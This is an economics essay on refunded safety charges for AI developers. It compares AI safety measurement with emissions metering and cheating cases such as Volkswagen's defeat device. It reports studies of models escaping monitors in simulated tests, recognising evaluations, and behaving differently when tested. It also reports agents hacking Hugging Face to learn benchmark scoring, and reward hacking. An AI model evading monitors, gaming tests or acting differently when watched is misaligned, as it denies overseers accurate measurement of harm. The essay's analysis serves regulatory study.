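AI monitoring may become less accurate as models improve, whereas a NOx meter does not lose accuracy when the boiler improves. The common approach is to have one AI model check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while it works, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI is a government research body that tests advanced models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring methods as new and their limits as poorly understood.

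In December 2026, the institute reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. In a simulated escape test, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

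These tests used special conditions, such as explicit instructions to hide reasoning or escape, so they do not show how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. But even a gradual loss of monitor sensitivity would matter for a charge. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 78% to 50% while actual harm stayed the same, recorded harm and the developer's bill before refunds would both fall by 36%, which would look like a safety improvement. If the loss were greatest for the most capable models, their developers would receive money from everyone else.

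One possible answer is to monitor what happens inside a model instead of what it writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability researchers are giving this more attention because they worry that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less. Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor used as an extra layer of protection is useful if it catches some of what the other layers miss, but one used for billing must catch a known and stable share.

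### What a clean record proves

The most serious failures may be so rare that even a perfect monitor records none. A clean record is still evidence, and statistics can show how much. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

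p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could therefore fail up to about 0.3% of the time. At that upper limit, 100 million conversations in a month would include about 300,000 failures. The same rule gives the earlier figure of three million uses without a failure for a rate below one in a million.

Measuring a rate takes many more trials than putting an upper limit on it. The random error in a count of failures is roughly the square root of the count, so an error of about 10% requires about 100 failures.

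| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to show that the rate is lower | Trials needed to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

A model also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate were one in two million, it would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million trials, and under this rule the regulator could not then certify its rate as below one in a million.

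The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers could reach three million trials by running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each. But if a model's failures depend mainly on the scenario, those runs count as closer to 3,000 independent trials, and the upper limit is closer to one in 1,000. If the monitor catches 78% of failures, the regulator needs about 3.8 million clean trials instead of three million. When the developer changes the model, the earlier trials apply only to the old version.

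Real use of a popular chatbot could provide three million conversations in less than a day, far more than most evaluations do. This makes the numbers in the table's second row achievable for failures that happen within a single conversation and that a monitor can recognise.

A catastrophe caused by AI may take many models and users over a long period to produce, so a single conversation is not the relevant trial. Suppose each trial is one developer operating for one year. Ten developers over four years then provide 40 trials. If none has caused a catastrophe, the upper limit on the probability is about 7% per developer per year. Conversations that went well during those years do not lower this limit unless someone can show how ordinary failures relate to catastrophic ones.

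A chimney meter gives a reading every hour, and a reading near zero means the plant is emitting almost nothing. A catastrophe produces nothing to measure until it happens. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, an annual probability of 7% per developer would justify charging each developer $70 billion a year, while a probability of one in 100,000 would justify $10 million. Forty developer-years without a catastrophe are compatible with both probabilities.

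## How hard the measure is to fake

Under a refunded charge, an operator lowers its charge as much by hiding a kilogram of emissions as by removing one, so the measure has to be hard to cheat. An operator can cheat in three ways. It can falsify the reading, for example by altering the meter's records. It can behave well only while being measured, for example by running its cleaning equipment only on test days. Or it can improve the score without improving what the score stands for, much as Danish farmers cut the kilograms of pesticide they used but hardly cut the number of doses.

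A second instrument can expose a falsified reading, but it will not reveal that a plant runs clean only on the day it is measured. Even perfect hourly readings will not help if the charged quantity is a poor guide to the harm.

### Chinese power stations and a satellite

In July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power stations. In less polluted regions the limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas to 200. In the most polluted and populous regions it fell to 50. Many plants already had continuous meters, and since late 2013 China had required some 14,000 firms to upload hourly readings to public websites.

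In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared these readings with NASA satellite measurements. Meter readings at 256 plants in four provinces fell by an average of about 14% after the deadline. The satellite cannot distinguish between plants that are close together, so the comparison covered only 35 plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within 35 km.

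| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in stack readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder limit | 200 | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Strictest limit | 50 | −50.9 | +0.4 |

The changes are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes, but a fall of 50.9 log points is a fall of 40%.

Where the limit was milder, the meters and the satellite both recorded a clear fall, and the two figures were almost identical (about 27 log points) for the most isolated plants. Where it was strictest, the meters recorded their largest fall and the satellite detected none. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that rising emissions from neighbouring factories had masked an improvement. They also looked at gaps in the data, which averaged 19 days. In the strict regions, plants reported much better compliance after such a gap than before it, while elsewhere there was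 little change.

This suggests falsification but does not prove it. Plants may instead have shifted production to units without meters, and every reading could still have been true. The sample is also small. The strict regions supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, equivalent to seven or eight plants, and the 95% range for the fall in their stack readings runs from about 4 to 98 log points. Not every plant cheated, either. After the deadline, plants in these regions reported meeting the new limit only about half the time, and a plant determined to cheat would not have reported exceeding it.

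China's penalties for falsifying data were historically lower than those for exceeding the emission limit, so a plant that could not meet the limit had a reason to falsify its data. Under a charge, the expected penalty has to exceed the money saved by under-reporting. If inspectors catch one false reading in five and hiding a kilogram of emissions saves SEK 50, the penalty must exceed SEK 250 to make hiding it unprofitable.

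A meter is trustworthy when its readings can be checked against an independent source. The satellite was valuable as such a source because no power station could influence it. It would be useless for billing, since it could check only 35 of the 256 plants, and for those it registered about half the change that the meters did. In Sweden, the agency's own audits and the yearly comparison with a laboratory provide the independent check.

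### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A Swedish operator has to arrange the laboratory comparison itself, which could compromise the laboratory's independence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines a severe case of this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

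The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

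The colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

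The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

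False readings could be harder to spot under a charge than under a limit. In Gujarat, they clustered just below the limit, but under a charge any lower reading saves the factory money, so false readings could appear at any level. The rechecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring properly. Under a charge, such careless auditing would have made clean factories pay for pollution they did not emit.

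Factories under both systems knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment only for the visit. An honest auditor would then have reported a low reading that was accurate only for that day.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device. The laboratory's instruments worked correctly, so more accurate ones would not have helped. Laboratory and road results can also differ without a defeat device.

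Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars on public roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxides as the standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The portable instruments provided an independent check on the cars' emissions, as the satellite did for the Chinese power stations. In September 2015 the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks.

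### How well AI models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose that a model recognises a share d of tests and mistakes a share f of real conversations for tests. It fails at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it does not. Then

real failure rate − measured failure rate = (d − f)·(b − a)

The first bracket is how well the model separates tests from real use. The second is how differently it behaves when it suspects a test. If either is zero, the test gives the right rate.

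Suppose a model classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests. It fails 1% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test and 10% of the time otherwise. It would then fail in 2.8% of tests but 8.2% of real conversations, so if the charge were based on tests, its developer would pay for about a third of the real failures.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the first bracket in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. If a model's ratings follow bell curves, the 80% and 20% in the example correspond to a score of about 0.88.

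In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best. Google's score rose from 0.76 to 0.87 across two versions, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83 across three. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 12 models, is now several versions old.

These scores depend partly on how the researchers ask. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered scores by up to 0.08. Every model, regardless of its developer, also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a developer's own traffic. A more basic limit is that Li and colleagues asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or may not act on it.

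### Whether models act differently

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how well 37 fairly small models, whose weights anyone can download, recognised tests. Twenty-four beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this ability was sensitivity to format, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question. When the researchers gave real requests the format of a test and tests the format of a casual request, the best score fell to 0.622.

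In a test of whether such cues change behaviour, 35 models received 200 harmful requests, with and without added wording about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, which is the effect that worries regulators. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant change.

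Some changes had the opposite effect. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. In another experiment, researchers altered the internal activity of a small Llama model to make it treat requests more like tests or more like real use. The model became riskier in the first case and safer in the second, by up to 7.5 points. A test would overstate the danger of a model that behaved like this.

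The models that were best at recognising tests changed their behaviour least in response to the added wording. The correlation between test recognition and change in behaviour was −0.79.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) studied newer models that were told nothing about a test. Each of eleven tasks paired an innocent instruction with a hidden danger. In one, an operator asks a robot to refrigerate whatever needs to be kept cold, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for chemicals. The six settings ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Another AI model then checked the tested models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test.

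All three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without.

However, suspicion was generally more common in chat, where unsafe actions were rarer. In the first chat setting, DeepSeek's model suspected a test in 61% of episodes and acted unsafely in 2%. In the simulator, it suspected a test in 29% and acted unsafely in 80%. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if suspicion had no effect on behavior. The last column estimates the size of that part from Alt's counts for each setting.

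| Model | Unsafe, with suspicion | Unsafe, without suspicion | Gap (points) | Gap expected if suspicion had no effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% | 39% | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 38% | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 63% | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The mix of settings explains more than 60% of the gap for the first two models and all of it for the third. The remaining five points or so could be due to chance. SayDo is therefore weak evidence that suspicion made these models safer. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the test probably called for mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid, and then mixed them.

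For the other three models, Alt found almost no sign of suspicion. None of the 603 reasoning summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 contained any. The two OpenAI models returned reasoning in only 179 episodes, and one of those showed suspicion. The models may still have recognised the test more often than this, because a summary can leave things out and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

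The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that they then behave better. But even a small change in behaviour during tests could distort a refunded charge, because the charge is sensitive to small differences between firms and the direction of the change seems to vary from model to model. The refund would cancel an error shared by every model, but if only one model failed less often in tests than in normal use, its developer would collect money from the other firms.

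### Awareness that nobody designed

A car can detect a laboratory test only if someone programs it to. Someone at Volkswagen had to write that software, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could hold the company responsible. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

A model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3, during training meant only to improve its capabilities, began to reason about how it was being tested. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A law against deliberate cheating would not cover this, because there may be no code to find and nobody who ordered it.

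A charge could make the problem worse. If a developer found that its model behaved better in tests than in real use, fixing the tests would make it pay more, so it would have a reason not to look for the difference. If it also trained the model to get better safety scores, the training would reward any habit that worked in tests, whether or not the habit carried over to real use. Models can also look for information about scoring on their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how their benchmark was scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

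### Training on the test

A model can also score better because it has seen the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published benchmark questions and discussions of the right answers. A model can then learn to refuse those requests while still answering similar ones. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident. A developer can also deliberately train a model on questions that resemble the test. Alt warns that SayDo is exposed to both problems because it is public, and Alt is preparing a separate set of tasks to keep secret.

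Secret questions can expose a misleadingly low failure rate on public ones. Suppose that a model fails 2% of 200 public questions and 10% of 200 secret ones of the same type and difficulty. The gap of 8 points has a standard error of about 2.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But testers usually have to send their questions to the developer's computers, so the developer could keep a copy. A regulator would therefore need a supply of new questions, with each set as difficult as the last so that scores remain comparable.

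Keeping questions secret does not help if a developer improves safety only in the kind of situation the test covers. In SayDo's first chat setting, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of episodes and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 4%. When the same models controlled the simulated robot, the rates were 80% and 0%. A charge based on the chat results would have slightly favoured DeepSeek. Alt suggests that safety training may cover conversations much better than robot control, which would produce this pattern without anyone trying to cheat.

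### Choosing what to report

A developer can mislead a regulator with results that are all true. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and its developer runs a 100-question test on it ten times. If the results vary at random, the lowest failure rate of the ten will average about 2%. A developer that reports only that run cuts its bill by more than half without falsifying anything.

An AI developer can also choose among benchmarks, model versions and settings, and benchmarks often disagree about which models are safest. Sweden prevents this kind of selection by counting every hour and billing most missing hours at a surcharge. An AI regulator could name the tests in advance and require the results of every run, but it would have to know how many runs took place.

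Restricting what outsiders may examine has a similar effect. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI disclosed these facts itself and published its own report on the wider incident, so this was not concealment. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, so they did not have one of the Gujarat auditors' conflicts of interest, but they depended on the company for data and could not choose the period they studied.

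### What could play the satellite's part

The satellite could check the power stations because sulphur dioxide leaves the chimney and enters air that anyone can measure. Some AI failures also leave traces outside the developer's control. An agent that breaks into another company's computers or sends fraudulent emails may leave records on other people's systems. If those records showed many more incidents than the developer had reported, they would contradict its figures, even if they were too incomplete to be used to calculate a bill.

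A private conversation usually leaves no such trace. If a chatbot helps someone plan a poisoning, perhaps only the user and the developer have a record of it, and the user is unlikely to report it.

For conversations, outside testers could open ordinary customer accounts and send requests without identifying themselves. This resembles the unannounced rechecks in Gujarat and needs little cooperation from the developer. This approach fails if the model recognises the requests as tests, but a regulator can check for that beforehand. Li and colleagues designed their method partly to measure how recognisable each benchmark is. Their results suggest that present benchmarks are easy to recognise. For a selection of them, three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average.

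Tests built from real conversations are more convincing. Li and colleagues remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one, so most of what the model reads is genuine. The earlier replies may still come from a different model, and they found that this affected how test-like the conversation looked even when they replaced several messages. Developers hold most of the conversations, so an outside body would need access to a sample that the developer had not selected.

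An inspector could also look inside the model. Nayan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their models' internal activity to distinguish test-like prompts from prompts resembling real use. It scored at least 0.98 on prompts they had reworded, even when the rewording made a model's own answers about the situation much less accurate. Such a classifier could help an inspector identify results from a model that had internally registered a test. The inspector might also be able to suppress that signal and repeat the test, like testing a car with its defeat device switched off. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which altering such signals changed models' safety-related behaviour. But in Nayan and colleagues' study, the classifier's results did not predict how accurately a model would say whether it was being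 tested. The inspector would also need access to the model's internal activity, which the developer of a closed model controls, whereas NASA could measure the air above power stations without their operators' permission.

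## How much mismatch between measure and harm a charge can bear

Inspection cannot make an AI safety measure impossible to game, and Sweden's NOx meters are also imperfect. A Swedish plant can pass its yearly check while paying for a fifth less NOx than the laboratory's readings imply. A regulator therefore has to decide whether charging for a flawed measure does more good than charging nothing, and the answer depends more on the kind of error than on its size.

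### Random error and distortion

Random error makes a score sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Suppose two developers of equal size have models that would each fail 7% of a very long safety test. A regulator tests each model on 100 questions and applies a refunded charge of $100,000 per percentage point of failures. Neither developer should owe the other anything, but their scores will usually differ by chance, and the resulting payment between them has a standard deviation of about $180,000.

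Random error makes a developer's bill less predictable but does not change what the developer can expect to gain by improving its model. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, suggests that risk aversion may matter less for firms than for individuals. Adding questions to the test also reduces the error, and a test of 10,000 questions would bring the standard deviation of the bill down to about $18,000.

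Distortion is a mismatch between what improves the score and what reduces the harm. More measurement does not reduce it, because a developer that can raise its score by training on questions like those on the test can still do so even if the test is made longer.

How a regulator measures can determine which kind of error it gets. Metering NOx on secret, randomly chosen days would add only random error to Swedish bills, but announcing the days in advance would add distortion.

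### Jobs with several tasks

The standard economic account of distortion is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which seeks to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. Its explanation is that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend more time drilling basic skills and less on creative thinking and writing. If the neglected tasks matter enough, a fixed wage is better than any bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure the tasks that compete for a worker's time, the weaker the bonus for the measurable ones should be.

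A company's safety staff face the same competition for their time. Engineers who spend a week raising a benchmark score cannot spend it looking for dangers that no benchmark covers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies other than a weaker bonus. An employer can restrict the competing activity, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A regulator could similarly ban developers from training on test questions. It could also charge for the failures it can count and leave the rest to inspectors, although the same engineers might still have to deal with both kinds of failure.

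The economist George Baker showed in 1992 how an imperfect measure can lead workers to put their effort into the wrong situations, which makes weaker incentives preferable. In 2002 he described the mismatch as an angle between what the employer values and what the measure rewards. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) adopts this approach and summarises a puzzle Baker used it to explain. Schools give pupils standardised tests but often do not pay teachers by the results, because the scores would become less informative if pay depended on them.

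### Safeguards and test polishing

Gibbons gives a version of this theory that is simple enough to solve by hand. Applied to an AI developer, it has two kinds of effort. The amount a₁ goes into real safeguards and a₂ into test polishing, meaning work that improves the score without making the model safer. Together they form a vector a = (a₁, a₂), and the effort costs the developer

½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²)

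so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A second vector, f, contains the harm that a unit of each effort prevents, in money. A third, g, contains the amount by which each effort lowers the measured harm. The total harm prevented is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and measured harm falls by g·a.

If the charge is t per unit of measured harm and the developer has a small share of the industry's output, it chooses a to maximise t(g·a) − ½|a|². The solution is

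a = t·g

The developer therefore divides its effort according to g, whatever f is. Society gains the harm prevented minus the cost of the effort:

gain = t(f·g) − ½t²|g|²

This is largest when

t = f·g / |g|²

A regulator that could observe effort directly would ask for a = f, which gives the ideal gain of ½|f|². Since f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g, the best charge achieves

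½|f|²cos²θ

or cos²θ of the ideal. If the measure rewards exactly what prevents harm, the angle is zero and the charge achieves everything. At 45 degrees it achieves half, and at 90 degrees nothing. The lengths of the vectors do not affect this share. A meter that always reads a fifth too low changes the length of g but not its direction, so a higher rate corrects it completely.

Suppose a unit of safeguards prevents one unit of harm and a unit of polishing prevents none, so f = (1, 0). The measure responds a little more to polishing than to safeguards, with g = (0.6, 0.8). The best rate, 0.6, yields 36% of the ideal gain. A regulator that trusted the measure would charge the full rate of 1, as if every measured unit were a unit of harm prevented. The developer would then do more of both kinds of effort, but the gain would fall to 20% of the ideal because so much effort would go into polishing.

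Polishing can also do harm. A developer might train its model to refuse anything that looks like a test question, including harmless requests, or to behave well only when it detects signs of a test. In a similar case that Gibbons mentions, Sears paid its car mechanics based on repair profits, and they misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. The table compares four cases. In the first, the measure cannot be polished, so g = (1, 0), and in the others g = (0.6, 0.8).

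| Effect of polishing | f | Best rate | Share of ideal gain at best rate | Share at full rate of 1 | Charge does net harm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing is impossible | (1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Wasteful | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 36% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Harmful | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 3% | −48% | 0.4 |
| Very harmful | (1, −1) | 0 | 0% | −70% | 0 |

In the third case, a full rate leaves society worse off than no charge. The ideal in that row includes undoing some polishing that the developer already does. If the developer does no polishing to begin with, the best charge achieves 4% of the ideal instead of 3%.

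The best rate falls gradually as the measure gets worse, so these results do not support a strict rule that a measure must meet certain conditions before anyone can base a charge on it. But Sweden's charge was unusually high, and a high rate is dangerous when the measure is distorted. A low rate may also produce too little benefit to justify the cost of testing. If a perfect charge were worth $100 million a year, the best charge in the third case would be worth about $3 million, before subtracting the regulator's evaluation costs.

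Random error can be added to the same model. Kaarbøe and Olsen derive the best rate as

t = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the error and r is how strongly the payer dislikes risk. If a measure has no distortion, with f = g = (1, 0), and rσ² is 1, the best rate is 0.5 and achieves half of the ideal gain. Averaging ten times as many independent readings cuts rσ² to 0.1 and raises the gain to 91%. For the measure that developers can wastefully polish, no number of readings raises the gain above 36%.

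### What the angle leaves out

The simple model assumes that polishing does not make safeguards more expensive, but it will if the same engineers do both. Suppose that each unit of polishing adds 0.75 to the cost of the next unit of safeguards, and vice versa. With g = (0.6, 0.8), the developer then responds to the charge by polishing and adds no safeguards. If polishing and safeguards compete even more strongly, a high enough charge can reduce safeguards below the level the developer would have chosen without one. Critics of test-based pay fear a similar effect on teaching.

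The cost of polishing matters too. *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006) shows that when some tasks are harder than others, a measure can't be judged only by how similar it is to the real goal. In the wasteful case, if a given amount of polishing cost four times as much as the same amount of safeguards, the best charge would achieve 69% of the ideal gain instead of 36%. If polishing cost only a quarter as much, the best charge would achieve 12%, and a full rate would do more harm than good. New secret questions and unannounced tests therefore make a charge more useful even if they make polishing more expensive without preventing it.

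Developers may also have reasons to polish their scores even without a charge. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers can benefit from good test scores without a bonus, because the scores make them look talented and may lead to higher pay later. AI companies likewise advertise good safety results. In the wasteful case, if customers already reward a developer by 0.3 per unit of improvement in its score, the best charge is another 0.3. If customers reward it by 0.6 or more, a charge on the score can only make things worse.

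The same problem can arise when a developer trains its model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the work of Holmstrom, Milgrom and Baker to AI alignment, treating the AI system as the worker. A developer that trained its model to lower the charged score would pass the regulator's distorted incentive on to the model, which might then lower the score without reducing the harm, in ways no engineer had thought of.

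### Estimating the mismatch

A regulator might hope to find the best rate by checking how closely the measure tracks harm today. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) gives some support for this. It shows that under certain conditions R², the share of the variation in harm that the taxed quantity accounts for, measures how much of the possible gain an imperfect tax achieves. If the correlation between the taxed quantity and harm is 0.6, R² is 0.36, the same figure as in the wasteful case.

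This makes sense for a tax that mainly changes which products people buy while the products stay the same. It can mislead badly when producers can change their scores. Suppose that no developer polishes before the charge begins. Developers' scores then differ only because their safeguards differ, so scores and harm are perfectly correlated and R² is 1. Once the charge begins, developers start to polish, and the regulator gets at most 36% of the ideal gain. Gibbons draws the same lesson from Baker's work, that a good measure induces valuable actions, whether or not it is highly correlated with the goal.

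A regulator learns more by comparing real and measured improvement after a charge has begun. In the simple model, a charge at rate t prevents t(f·g) of harm and lowers measured harm by t|g|². The ratio of the first to the second, f·g/|g|², is also the best rate. If 60% of the measured improvement is real, the regulator should therefore charge 60% of the full rate.

Between 2018 and 2023, European cars with combustion engines improved by 16% in official tests but only 1% on the road. If a feebate had caused both changes, its best rate would have been less than a tenth of the damage per gram. That calculation is possible only because the cars have fuel meters. An AI regulator would need a similar independent measure of harm, at least for a sample of uses. It would also have to repeat the comparison after raising the rate, because a higher rate may make it worthwhile to find new ways to improve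 the measured result without reducing harm.

### The case for a crude charge

Supporters of a charge can argue that this caution overlooks the harm that continues without one. Having no charge is the same as setting a rate of zero, which is certainly wrong if the harm is real. Even a badly set charge may remove much of the harm that a regulator would leave untouched while waiting for a good measure.

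Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make this argument about a tax on automation. In their model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings. The workers then have less to spend, but the lost sales fall on every firm in the industry, so each firm automates more than would be best for all of them. The resulting loss is proportional to the square of the gap between actual and efficient automation. If a tax is a fraction x of the correct one, it removes

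1 − (1 − x)²

of the loss. A tax at a tenth of the correct rate removes 19%, and one at half the correct rate removes 75%. A tax that is 50% too high also removes 75%.

In one numerical example, AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, and competitive firms automate twice as much as they should. If the wage were $50,000, the correct tax would be $17,500 for each job automated. The government could set the tax up to 50% too low or too high, anywhere from $8,750 to $26,250, and still remove at least three-quarters of the loss from excess automation.

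Small charges are effective because the first steps cost the firm very little. Without a tax, a firm automates until automating one more job would add no profit, so leaving that last job unautomated costs it almost nothing, while everyone else gains the full benefit. Economists call this a first-order gain because it grows in proportion to the tax, while the firm's cost grows with the square of the tax. Sweden's experience fits this, since about a third of the early NOx reductions cost little or nothing.

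The two-effort model gives the same result. In its formula for the gain, t(f·g) − ½t²|g|², the second term is negligible when t is small, so a small charge does good whenever f·g is positive, as it is even in the third row of the table. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage does not contradict this, because their workers' tasks compete for attention, so a bonus can reduce effort that the employer values.

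The difference is that firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model can reduce their tax only by keeping more workers, because every automated task displaces exactly one worker. The tax therefore measures exactly what causes the harm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the government would have to observe how much each firm automates, and suggest using mandatory reports, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. If a firm could instead lower its reported automation by hiring a contractor that used AI, it could cut its tax without keeping any more workers, and the tax would need its own f and g.

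A supporter can therefore accept errors in the rate much more readily than errors in the direction of the incentive. If polishing in the earlier example did more than 0.75 units of harm per unit of effort, f·g would be negative. The first-order gain would become a first-order loss, so even the smallest charge would make things worse.

### Why a refund adds to the danger

Three developers, A, B and C, handle equal numbers of uses. A's and B's models each do $10 of harm per thousand uses, and C's does $16. C improves its score without reducing the harm, so its measured harm is only $4. The charge equals the measured harm, and the table shows what C pays or receives per thousand uses.

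| | True score | Polished score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax | C pays $16 | C pays $4 |
| Refunded charge | C pays $4 | C receives $4 |

C gains $12 by polishing under the tax but only $8 under the refunded charge, because polishing also shrinks the refund. The refund therefore gives C no extra reason to polish. But under the tax C still pays for each use, whereas under the refunded charge it profits from the scheme and can use the money to cut its prices. This can help C, the most dangerous developer, to grow, and each thousand uses that move to it from A or B cause another $6 of harm.

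If all three developers lower their scores by the same amount without reducing harm, the refund cancels the gain, but each has still paid for the effort. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a similar race in automation. When AI makes each firm more productive, every firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, and the gains cancel out because they all do it. Under a refunded charge, such a race would also lower the industry's average score every year, which the public could easily mistake for progress.

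Their own proposal is to return the money to firms as a lump sum, regardless of how much they produce. C would still save money by polishing, but it would pay $4 for each additional thousand uses instead of profiting from them. Firms would then have more reason to cut output than they do in Sweden. That may be acceptable for a harm that is hard to measure, since lower output would also reduce the harm that the score doesn't measure.

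## Measurable substitutes: compute, tokens, safety spending and recorded harm

A regulator that distrusts safety scores could charge for something easier to measure. Proposals include taxing the computing that goes into a model, the text it generates for sale and the electricity it uses, and giving tax relief for developers' safety spending. The regulator could also charge for harm after it happens.

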